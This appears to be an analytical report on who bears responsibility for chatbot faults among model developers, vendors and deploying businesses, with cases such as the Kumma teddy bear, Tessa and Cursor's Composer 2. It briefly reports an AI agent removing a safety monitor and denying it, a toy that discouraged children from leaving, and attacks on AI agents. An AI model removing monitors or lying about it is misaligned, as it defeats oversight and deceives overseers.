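OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec and last revised them in October 2026. The Spec uses "developer" for a company that builds an application on OpenAI's API, so in Tarn Air's case the word means the vendor and the airline, not OpenAI. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, business customers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the business.

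Every instruction has a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gives the order below, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives most of the limits on changing each level.

| Level | What it contains | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Hard limits, for example on helping with catastrophic or physical harm | Nobody, in any conversation |
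| System | Further rules from OpenAI | OpenAI only |
| Developer | The instructions of the vendor and the deployer | OpenAI's higher rules |
| User | The end user's requests, and defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity | The deployer; users can also change the defaults, but only explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults on tone and style | The deployer or the user, even by implication |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the guideline against swearing as an example of the lowest level, which a user implicitly lifts by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with the previous version and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

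Tarn Air therefore has a lot of control over what its chatbot says. It can confine the chatbot to questions about flights, and a passenger can't lift that restriction by asking. It can also loosen some defaults. Objectivity is a user-level default, so the airline could explicitly tell the model to recommend only its own flights, as long as this broke no law. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, but that promise covers OpenAI's own products, not Tarn Air's app.

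The October revision gave deployers a little more freedom over agents. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and disclosing side effects, such as irreversible actions, from the root level to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but adds that it may make little difference in practice. OpenAI has also restricted deployers, adding a root-level section in October 2025 that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. On paper, the maker of the talking bear can't override that section.

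Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It ranks Anthropic first, then "operators", its word for companies that build on the API, then users. It compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow an operator's odd instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. For example, if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should guess, as a new employee would, that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. An operator gets less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. Operators can restrict what Claude does by default, unlock some things it would otherwise not do, and decide how much of this users may change.

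The constitution gives users some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk, and it should not claim to be human to someone who sincerely asks. It should also refuse to manipulate users against their interests or to help an operator act illegally against them. So Tarn Air may tell Claude not to discuss compensation, in which case Claude would tell the passenger only that it can't help with that, but the airline may not have Claude invent a deadline to pressure the passenger into dropping a claim.

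Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's rules as principles of action, in contrast with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's approach makes responsibility easier to allocate, because it is easier for an investigator to look up who had the authority to override a given default than to check whether a model has shown good judgement.

Neither ranking has a separate level for the vendor, so neither determines which instruction should take priority when the vendor's template conflicts with Tarn Air's additions. The two companies have to resolve such conflicts before the text reaches the model.

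The rankings also do little to prevent unintentional errors. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that a model may give some implicit authority to what its tools return, if this fits what the user wants. A search of the airline's documents is one such tool, so a model that retrieves last year's refund policy and repeats it accurately may be doing what OpenAI intends.

### Whether models follow the ranking

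OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same admission about the October version. OpenAI gives several reasons. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, or may accidentally teach the opposite of a rule. No training can cover every situation that millions of users create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

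Researchers test obedience by giving a model two conflicting instructions, one from a higher level and one from a lower, and counting how often the model follows the higher-level one. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 3,538 examples across nine tasks, including some in which the instructions agreed. Every model did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Today's models are far more capable than those of early 2025, so that figure is a poor guide to the newest ones, but it is more relevant to businesses that still run models from that period.

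OpenAI released its own test, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. It uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models do broadly better than older ones, and attributes a small part of the improvement to grading the older models against rules written later. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the questions, but it has published them, so others can check. Because the test covers the whole Spec, Tarn Air could not learn from a high overall score how often its chatbot would obey the airline's ban on promises when a passenger keeps insisting.

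The airline could test for itself how often its chatbot makes promises that the refund rules forbid. It could write 200 messages from passengers who want an exception, run each one ten times, and count how many of the 2,000 replies make such a promise. Each message needs repeating because a language model can answer it differently each time. A failure rate of 1%, or 20 replies, might be acceptable for a chatbot that only gives information but not for one that pays refunds. For payments, the airline would do better to set a limit in the payment software, which applies whatever the model writes.

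Even a developer can't always rely on its models to obey it. Constantin reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### What survives when another company adapts the model

Fine-tuning gives a deployer more control than a system prompt because it changes the model's parameters. Hopkins and colleagues tested how much of the original developer's influence remains after fine-tuning. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on Waterbirds, a collection of photographs of land birds and water birds in front of land or water. A classifier should identify the bird, but water birds mostly appear in front of water, so it may learn to rely on the background instead. They treated the background as a stand-in for a trait such as race or sex, which should not affect the answer.

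An imaginary upstream company trained a base model to keep this quantity as low as possible:

loss = classification error + α × unfairness

The number α sets how much weight the company gives to fairness relative to accuracy, and the researchers varied it from 0 to 25.6. One measure of unfairness is the gap between how often the model gives a particular answer for each background. If it answers "water bird" for 70% of pictures with water and 40% of those with land, the gap is 30 percentage points. An imaginary downstream company then fine-tuned the base model with its own fairness measure and α.

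The downstream company could undo the upstream company's fairness, but the more strongly the base model had pursued fairness, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness the downstream company could reach. The kind of fairness chosen upstream also affected the results more than the kind chosen downstream. Hopkins and colleagues stress that fairness is only an example. A developer that ignores fairness has also made a choice with downstream effects.

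In the case of the talking bear, each company could fairly complain about the other. The toy company's fine-tuning might remove one of the developer's safeguards, so the developer can't guarantee how the finished bear will behave. But the toy company might be unable to make the bear both affectionate and honest because of choices in the base model that it can't see. The experiment used small image classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large language model. The finding also doesn't apply to a vendor that only writes prompts.

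#### Explanations passed down the chain

In the other case study by Hopkins and colleagues, an employer must explain a decision made with a hiring tool that relies partly on other companies' models to read CVs and letters. The employer can study its own model, but for the rest it has to combine explanations from its suppliers.

Hopkins and colleagues used a common type of explanation that estimates how much the result would change if each input changed slightly. Suppose a CV-reading service adds 2 points for each extra year of experience, and a hiring tool adds 3 to the final score for each of those points. An extra year then adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the final score. If each company overestimates its own effect by 10%, the combined estimate is 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high. With four companies making the same error, it would be 46% too high. They proved that, under certain assumptions,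 the error in the final explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain of companies.

They then built chains of small neural networks, with made-up data, and compared two explanations of each result, one computed from the whole system at once and the other assembled from each part's own explanation. The two explanations differed more when the chain was longer and when each company had more suppliers. A rejected applicant who acted on the assembled explanation would also have to change more about their application to get a different decision.

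Someone with access to the whole system around a rented chatbot can investigate its answers by varying the inputs and watching the output, without asking any supplier for an explanation. The paper mostly sets this method aside. Hopkins and colleagues assume that companies would avoid it because each explanation takes hundreds or thousands of queries. That would be expensive for every decision, but Tarn Air only needs to explain the answers that passengers dispute. At one cent per exchange, 1,000 reruns would cost $10.

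#### Harm from parts that each work

Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for the way effects build up from one component to the next. A component can add information, change how the model behaves, bring in the user's history, remove content or change how the answer is presented. Each change can strengthen or cancel another.

In their example of the workplace chatbot, the components turned a passing complaint into a formal report. Components can also spoil a good reply. Suppose a child tells the bear that they hate school. The model also receives a stored memory that the child said the same thing last week, and a system prompt instructing it to be the child's best friend. It writes a sympathetic reply that ends by suggesting the child talk to a teacher. A privacy filter deletes the mention of the teacher, because the company doesn't want the bear discussing other people, and another component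 shortens the reply to two sentences. The child hears only that school sounds awful and that the bear will always be there.

Neumann and Singh argue that auditors usually examine either the model alone or the finished application as a black box. Examining the model alone misses what happens between the components, and black-box testing can find a bad reply without showing where it came from. Their argument is conceptual, so they don't estimate how often cascades cause harm. But it supports giving some responsibility to whoever assembles the product, usually the vendor or the deployer, because the developer doesn't have the other parts to test.

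### The Kumma teddy bear

A real teddy bear caused much the same trouble in 2025. Werner (2025), in *Annual “Trouble in Toyland” Report Warns AI Toys Pose Growing Safety, Privacy*, says that the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, published its annual report on dangerous toys on November 13. PIRG's researchers had tested four toys with built-in chatbots, which Data Privacy and Security Insider says are marketed for children aged 3 to 12. The worst was Kumma, a bear made by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

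The AI teddy bear Kumma told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* reports that the bear warned that matches were for grown-ups, then explained step by step how to light one. The bear also described sexual fetishes and asked which would be the most fun to explore. PIRG wrote, in a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), that one toy discussed sex at length and introduced ideas the researchers had not raised. Two of the toys sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving when they said they had to go.

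OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models the day after the report, for violating its policies. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit. The bear was back on sale by the following month. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

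FoloToy controlled a lot. It chose the model, decided to sell the bear for children, and knew who would be talking to it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what is in the conversation, which rarely shows the user's full situation. An explanation of a fetish may be acceptable in a reply to an adult but is plainly unacceptable from a toy, and FoloToy was the company that could tell the model whether the user was an adult or a child. PIRG found the faults just by talking to the bear, and FoloToy could have done the same before selling it.

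The quick repair is further evidence of FoloToy's control. It could not retrain GPT-4o, so it probably changed the instructions, the filters or the choice of model. But the retest covered only the finished bear, and OpenAI may have changed something too, so the repair doesn't show how much GPT-4o had contributed to the problem. If a model warns about matches and then explains how to light one, or steers a conversation further into sex than the user has taken it, that weakness matters in other products too.

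PIRG also found that safeguards varied between toys, and that the toys generally behaved more suitably for children than chatbots for adults do. The variation suggests that toymakers influence what their toys say, but the evidence would be stronger if all the toys had used the same model.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy, but it could also control how its models respond to young people. Cutting off a customer protects children immediately, but it can't correct one kind of reply while leaving the rest of the toy working. Landymore wonders whether OpenAI would also suspend Mattel, the maker of Barbie, with which it had announced a partnership that summer. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec, including refusals of sexual roleplay and dangerous activities. It wrote them with ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17 in mind, so they were not designed for the age group FoloToy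 was selling to.

A developer may correct a tendency in one product but not in others. In October 2026 OpenAI reduced flattery in the GPT-6 model for ChatGPT's free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, but left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A toy company waiting for a less flattering model therefore can't assume that an improvement in ChatGPT will reach the model its bear uses.

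End users had the least control. A parent could take the bear away after hearing it say something alarming but couldn't read its instructions beforehand, and a five-year-old could do neither.

### Settling a disputed fault

These cases suggest a rough division of faults by who could have prevented them:

| Fault | Who can prevent it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot repeats an outdated policy | Deployer | Remove the old document |
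| The search tool returns the wrong passage | Vendor | Fix the search for all its customers |
| The instructions invite unsuitable replies | Whoever wrote them | Rewrite them and test with the intended audience in mind |
| The model often ignores clear instructions | Developer | Train it further; the deployer can only limit the damage |
| Fine-tuning removes a safeguard | Whoever fine-tuned the model | Repeat the safety tests afterwards |
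| Sound components cause harm together | Whoever assembles them | Test the finished product |
| A passenger uses a forged document to get a refund | The passenger, and to some extent the deployer | Check documents before paying |

The division can change with the product. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering versions of its models for healthcare that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. If OpenAI maintains that index and leaves outdated advice in it, it is in the same position as Tarn Air was with its old refund policy.

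When the companies disagree, an expert can replace one component at a time and run the same conversations again. Suppose a toy company blames the model for its bear's habit of discouraging children from leaving, and the developer blames the toy company's prompt. The expert could simulate 1,000 conversations with each combination of two prompts and two models, and count those in which the bear tries to keep the child talking. The results might look like this:

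| | Neutral prompt | Toy company's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's model | 10 | 200 |
| Another developer's model | 8 | 20 |

With these invented figures, both companies are partly right. The developer's model rarely fails under a neutral prompt, so the toy company's prompt is necessary for most of the failures. But the same prompt causes far fewer failures in the other model, which suggests the developer could have made its model more resistant. If the other model had also failed about 200 times, the prompt would explain nearly all the failures. If the developer's model had failed 180 times with the neutral prompt, the toy company would have a strong case against the developer.

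At 5.5 cents each, the 4,000 conversations would cost $220, and reading them at a minute each would take about 67 hours. The test would be cheap compared with a lawsuit over an injured child, but not compared with a $400 refund. It shows what caused the failures, but a court would still have to decide whether a failure rate of 200 in 1,000 makes the model defective and which company should have acted.

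The expert also needs the same version of the model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available through the API, so somebody could still have run this test on the model behind Kumma. If a developer withdraws a model completely, only the developer can rerun the test, and only if it has kept a copy of the model.

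## Who learns of a fault, and when

An expert can test a disputed fault only after somebody has noticed it. The company that first hears of a fault often can't fix it. When a passenger complains to Tarn Air, for example, only the developer can retrain the model. Conversely, if a developer finds in testing that its model tends to agree with distressed children, the toy company won't know unless the developer tells it.

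Duties that follow knowledge therefore depend on companies passing on what they know. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers report a model's risks to downstream companies, regulators, users and the people affected. They accept that a developer may leave details of security weaknesses out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. A working system would move at least five kinds of information:

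| Information | Direction | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and known limits | Down | Trade secrets, and the fear that a written record of a risk will help someone sue |
| Notice of changes to the model or software | Down | Contracts that allow changes without separate notice |
| Complaints | Up | Deployers that treat each complaint as a one-off, and suppliers with no clear place to send it |
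| Chat logs | Up | Privacy law, confidentiality promises and short storage periods |
| Incident reports | Up, and across to other customers | Usually no duty to report, and the risk of bad publicity |

Businesses need to pass on complaints because a small business is unlikely to notice a rare fault on its own. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 50,000, and a clinic's chatbot has 500 conversations a month. The clinic would see the fault about once every eight years. Across 1,000 such clinics, the fault would occur about ten times a month. A vendor that serves them all could notice a pattern, but only if the clinics report the cases or let the vendor read the logs.

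The clinic has a good reason not to share its logs, which may contain patients' symptoms. A vendor could still report a fault by rewriting the exchange with invented details, checking that the model makes the same mistake, and sending the developer the rewritten version. That takes work, and a vendor that pays by the token has little reason to test its supplier's model for free.

### What developers publish

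*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no items about what they make public. This is the latest edition, published in December 2025, and it covers each company's main model as of May 2025. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

The fall is partly an effect of the method, because 55 of the 100 items and some of the companies were new. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. Developers also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

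Four of the five developers on Salesforce's menu appear in the table below. The fifth, Nvidia, declined to take part. The last four columns give the share of items in each group for which the company published enough information.

| Developer | Total score | Safeguards and advice for customers | Amount and type of use | Who uses the model, and with what effects | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
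| Anthropic | 46 | 100% | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| Google | 41 | 100% | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Amazon | 39 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 100% | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 75% | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The large developers publish a lot of advice on how to use their models safely but very little about how people use them. No company gave detailed figures on the amount of use.

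IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, have high scores, but a developer can score high for openness in this index without knowing how deployers' customers use its models. Wan and colleagues give a point to a company that admits it lacks a piece of information and names the party that has it. IBM and Writer both said that they lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what. That admission probably helped their scores on use.

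Developers gave several reasons for refusing. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 items, calling the information proprietary. Google worried that figures on computing, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets. These reasons are plausible for training methods, but a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a count of complaints about wrong answers. For some downstream effects, Google instead said they were hard to measure.

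Fear of lawsuits may explain another gap. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely. Reporting could also protect developers, because a developer that warned a toy company about a known weakness can answer a claim that it failed to warn.

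All 13 developers published a log of changes to their models, but six of them, including Amazon and Meta, had no public procedure for numbering and retiring versions. In 2024, Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. A year later, it had published no such procedure for its newer Nova models, although its cloud service still labelled each model with its life-cycle stage.

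The index measures only what developers tell the public. They may tell paying customers more, and the AI Act's Article 53 documents go to vendors rather than the public. So even if a developer scores low, Tarn Air's vendor may know more than the airline's passengers do.

### 1,901 incidents and the companies' own filings

If developers and deployers don't publish reports of harm voluntarily, the law might require them to. American securities law is one of the few laws that require public disclosure of AI risks. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared these descriptions with what later went wrong.

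The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used Anthropic's Claude models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. The models' labels closely matched a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether the company had named that type of risk beforehand, and whether it named it in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

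The company never disclosed the type of risk in 950 cases, or 50%. It disclosed it both before and after the incident in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven. Companies reported just 33 of the incidents themselves, or 1.7%.

These figures cover all kinds of AI, including Tesla crashes and changes to Google's search results, so they don't measure how chatbot companies behave. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. A missing disclosure doesn't mean that a company broke the law. A $400,000 loss on refunds could be serious for Tarn Air and still be too small to interest an investor in Alphabet.

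But the test was easy to pass. A company got credit for a general warning, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed", if it matched the type of risk. Even when Allmendinger and colleagues accepted a warning about any harm from AI, a quarter of the incidents remained undisclosed.

Companies had named the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the AI system, but in only 24% where they deployed someone else's, as businesses with rented chatbots do. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks particular to AI, such as a supplier changing the system without telling the deployer.

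The undisclosed share of incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies seem to have learned little from their own mistakes. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a new type of risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most companies started after the release of ChatGPT, when AI's risks were being widely discussed.

One of the 1,901 incidents involved Meta's Instagram support tool. Meta warned investors in January 2026 about attacks on AI agents, and intruders began taking over accounts in April. In its next filing, Meta reworded the warning but added nothing about this type of risk. Meta described such attacks in its filings only as a possibility, so investors had to learn of the takeovers from the press.

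The study's coverage of model suppliers has two gaps. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no annual filings to compare, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so a later version could include it. The main results also leave out developers whose models run inside another company's product. Adding them brought in only 53 more incidents and left the undisclosed share at 50%. The increase may be small partly because news reports often don't mention whose model a product uses.

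Even incidents that become public often do so late. Among records that gave both dates, the date a database listed for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of incidents the gap was at least 485 days. By the time a typical incident becomes public, the developer's copy of the conversation is probably gone (OpenAI normally keeps it for 30 days at most), so an investigation depends on whatever the vendor or the end user saved.

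### Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, and its vendor disagreed about whether NEDA knew what kind of chatbot it was offering. NEDA had funded researchers to build Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The version they tested could give only prewritten answers. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the work, said the team knew AI wasn't ready for these users.

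Cass operated Tessa as a free service. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a generative AI question-and-answer feature that let Tessa write new replies. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. The Daily Beast also quotes her as saying that Cass did not consult NEDA.

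Both could be telling the truth. A contract can let a supplier improve its software without notifying the customer each time, and a customer can sign it without realising that an "upgrade" might replace a fixed script with a program that writes its own answers. The news reports don't quote the contract, so we can't tell from them who was right.

NEDA and Cass had early warnings that something was wrong. In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorders organisation, in which Tessa divided food into "healthy" and "unhealthy". The wording soon disappeared, but the parties disagreed about its source. Rauws said that it came from the prewritten script and not from generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the researchers had written it.

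Rauws said that in early 2023 NEDA gave Cass a second warning, about an answer outside its guidelines. According to Rauws, the answer came from the generative feature and Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson did not know which event Rauws meant, and Cass refused to give details, citing its privacy policy and the need for the user's permission. If Rauws is right, NEDA reported a bad answer but may not have learned what produced it, and Cass missed an obvious chance to explain.

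A member of the public finally spread the news. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders and received a calorie limit and a weekly weight-loss target. Maxwell posted about it on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline within 24 hours. Gizmodo notes that outsiders could not tell how many of the roughly 2,500 users had received similar advice.

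A deployer in NEDA's position could have protected itself with little effort by requiring the vendor to get its written agreement before switching on generative replies. It could also have asked the chatbot the same question ten times every month, in slightly different words. A scripted bot mostly repeats its sentences exactly, so answers worded differently each time would have revealed the change.

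### Cursor's Composer 2

Businesses may also not know whose model they are using. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer and reading the model's name in a request.

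Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

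Nobody seems to have been harmed, and Composer 2 writes code rather than answering customers. But if researchers had found a security weakness in Kimi K2.5 that week, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to think it might affect them. Even if they had known of the connection, they would have needed to test Composer 2, because Cursor's further training could have removed the weakness or left it in place.

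According to Robinson's figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot used for the base model. That is about nine times the EU's threshold for becoming the provider of a new model, so in the EU Cursor would probably have to provide the model's documentation itself.

An airline passenger couldn't repeat the discovery, because the vendor's server calls the model and doesn't send its name to the passenger's phone. A rule like China's, which requires services to display the name of a rented model, would solve this at almost no cost to the vendor. Developers aren't much more open about their own models' origins. Only seven of the 13 in the transparency index disclosed which other models theirs depended on.

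### Testing whether reporting duties work

Outsiders exposed the faults in Tessa and in the Kumma bear, and the companies responded within about a day. This suggests that publicity can speed up repairs, but cases that reach the news are a poor guide to the rest. Some better evidence comes from other fields. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them.

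The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. This duty will probably start with the Act's other high-risk rules, which will apply first to uses such as hiring, and eight months later to AI in regulated products. During those eight months, researchers could compare systems covered by the duty with systems not yet covered.

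It would be better to measure the effect of a reporting duty by how long each fault lasts than by counting incidents, because the duty increases the number of recorded faults even if the real number falls. Companies would record when a fault first affected someone, when the first complaint arrived, when a company able to fix it learned of it, and when that company fixed it. Suppose the median time from complaint to repair fell from 60 days to 30 for systems with the duty, and from 60 to 45 for similar systems without it. The duty would then account for about 15 days of the 30-day drop, and general progress for the rest.

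Companies would need to start recording these dates before the duty begins, and few have a reason to do so. An authority would also have to check a sample of repairs. A vendor can close a complaint by deleting one bad sentence, as happened with Tessa's advice about snacks, while the chatbot keeps making the same kind of mistake.

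## Whether a business can leave its model supplier

If a vendor keeps deleting individual bad sentences without fixing the underlying fault, Tarn Air can threaten to switch vendors. People who want contracts to determine who bears losses rely on that threat, because a supplier has little reason to offer better terms to a customer that can't leave. People who expect developers of unreliable models to lose customers to competitors also rely on it.

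How hard it is for the airline to leave depends on the supplier. It may be able to change the model just by picking another one from Salesforce's menu and testing it. To leave the vendor, it would have to replace the search tool, the templates, the staff controls and the connections to the booking and payment systems. A deployer with an off-the-shelf chatbot may therefore depend much more on its vendor than on the model's developer.

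### What switching involves

A business that built its own chatbot on a developer's API can send its text to another developer within a day or so. Getting the chatbot to work as well as before takes longer:

| What the business has | What happens when it changes developer |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The words carry over, but the new model may follow them differently, so staff have to retest and often rewrite them |
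| Tools | Developers use different formats for tool requests, so programmers have to adapt the code and test every action again |
| Stored history | Conversations on the business's own servers carry over, but it has to export any that the old developer stores |
| Fine-tuned version | A fine-tuned closed model stays with its developer, so the business has to train a new one from its old examples |
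| Security approval | The new supplier needs its own review and its own agreement on personal data |
| Cloud commitment | A business that promised to spend a fixed sum with one cloud company may still owe it |

Approving a new model supplier can take a large company longer than the programming needed to switch. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, points out that a company with three developers has to do three security reviews, reconcile three styles of model documentation and monitor three sets of data storage rules.

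Switching models may not save enough to justify the work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Tarn Air's two million conversations cost $110,000 at the Sonnet price, so switching to an open-weight model could save about $99,000. If the rewriting and testing took $50,000 of staff time, the airline would recover that in about six months, assuming it has two million conversations a year. A clinic with 500 conversations a month spends $330 a year on the model and would save less than $300, which wouldn't pay for a day of a programmer's time. A vendor with 1,000 such clinics could save almost $300,000, so it has a reason to look for a cheaper model, but it may not pass any of the savings on to the clinics.

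### How often businesses switch

Surveys suggest that large companies use models from several developers but rarely drop a developer. Costa cites a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at very large companies, in which 81% said their company used at least three model families, up from 68% in mid-2025. The 81% includes companies that were only testing a model. In another survey, only 11% of teams had changed developer in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same developer. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, ran the first survey. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, ran the second.

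Costa argues that companies use models from several developers because the models are good at different things. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, began with OpenAI alone and added Anthropic and Google after its own tests found that no single model was best at all legal tasks. This is reasonable, but companies would also rarely change developer if changing were too difficult, so we can't tell from the 11% figure alone which explanation is right.

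Payment records show more movement. The payments company Ramp reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that about 4% of businesses cancelled their OpenAI or Anthropic subscriptions or contracts each month. At a constant rate, that would be 39% in a year (1 − 0.96¹²). Ramp concluded at the time that businesses were adding Anthropic rather than replacing OpenAI, because 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. But in May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Ramp's figures are a poor guide to how easily an airline could change the model behind its customer service, because they include subscriptions to assistants for a company's own staff, and an employee can change assistant in an afternoon.

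Demirer and colleagues measured how much text businesses sent to each model through Microsoft's cloud. In any given month, more than half of the firms used only one model. Most of the others sent over 90% of their text to a single model, which suggests that they were mainly experimenting with the rest. Microsoft's cloud offered few widely used models from developers other than OpenAI at the time, so many firms that used several models probably used several from OpenAI. Some may also have used Claude through another cloud, which the researchers couldn't see.

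The researchers also studied OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. Yet Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the service at some point that year. OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch because the service is designed for switching, and *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that it handles just under 1% of the market.

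The evidence suggests that many large companies already have a contract with a second developer, but that far fewer have a second model tested and ready to take over. None of these sources gives a figure for small deployers that buy from a vendor.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Anthropic gave Windsurf, a programming tool, less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its access to Claude in June 2025. News had just leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed this was the main reason and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

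Windsurf described its response in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of Cognition, which later bought the company. Other companies that hosted Claude could supply some capacity, but not enough. Windsurf therefore removed the affected models for free and trial users unless they brought their own Anthropic account, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. The disruption affected both Windsurf, which paid for the discount, and those users, who lost the models or had to pay Anthropic directly.

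Windsurf had done much of what a careful customer should do. It already offered another developer's model and had other sources of Claude, and it says it was willing to pay. It could keep operating, but it couldn't replace the model many of its users wanted. Paying users regained direct access to Claude in mid-July, after the OpenAI deal had collapsed and Cognition had agreed to buy Windsurf.

### The government withdraws two models

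A year later, Anthropic itself had almost no warning when the US government barred all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived on June 12, 2026, and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

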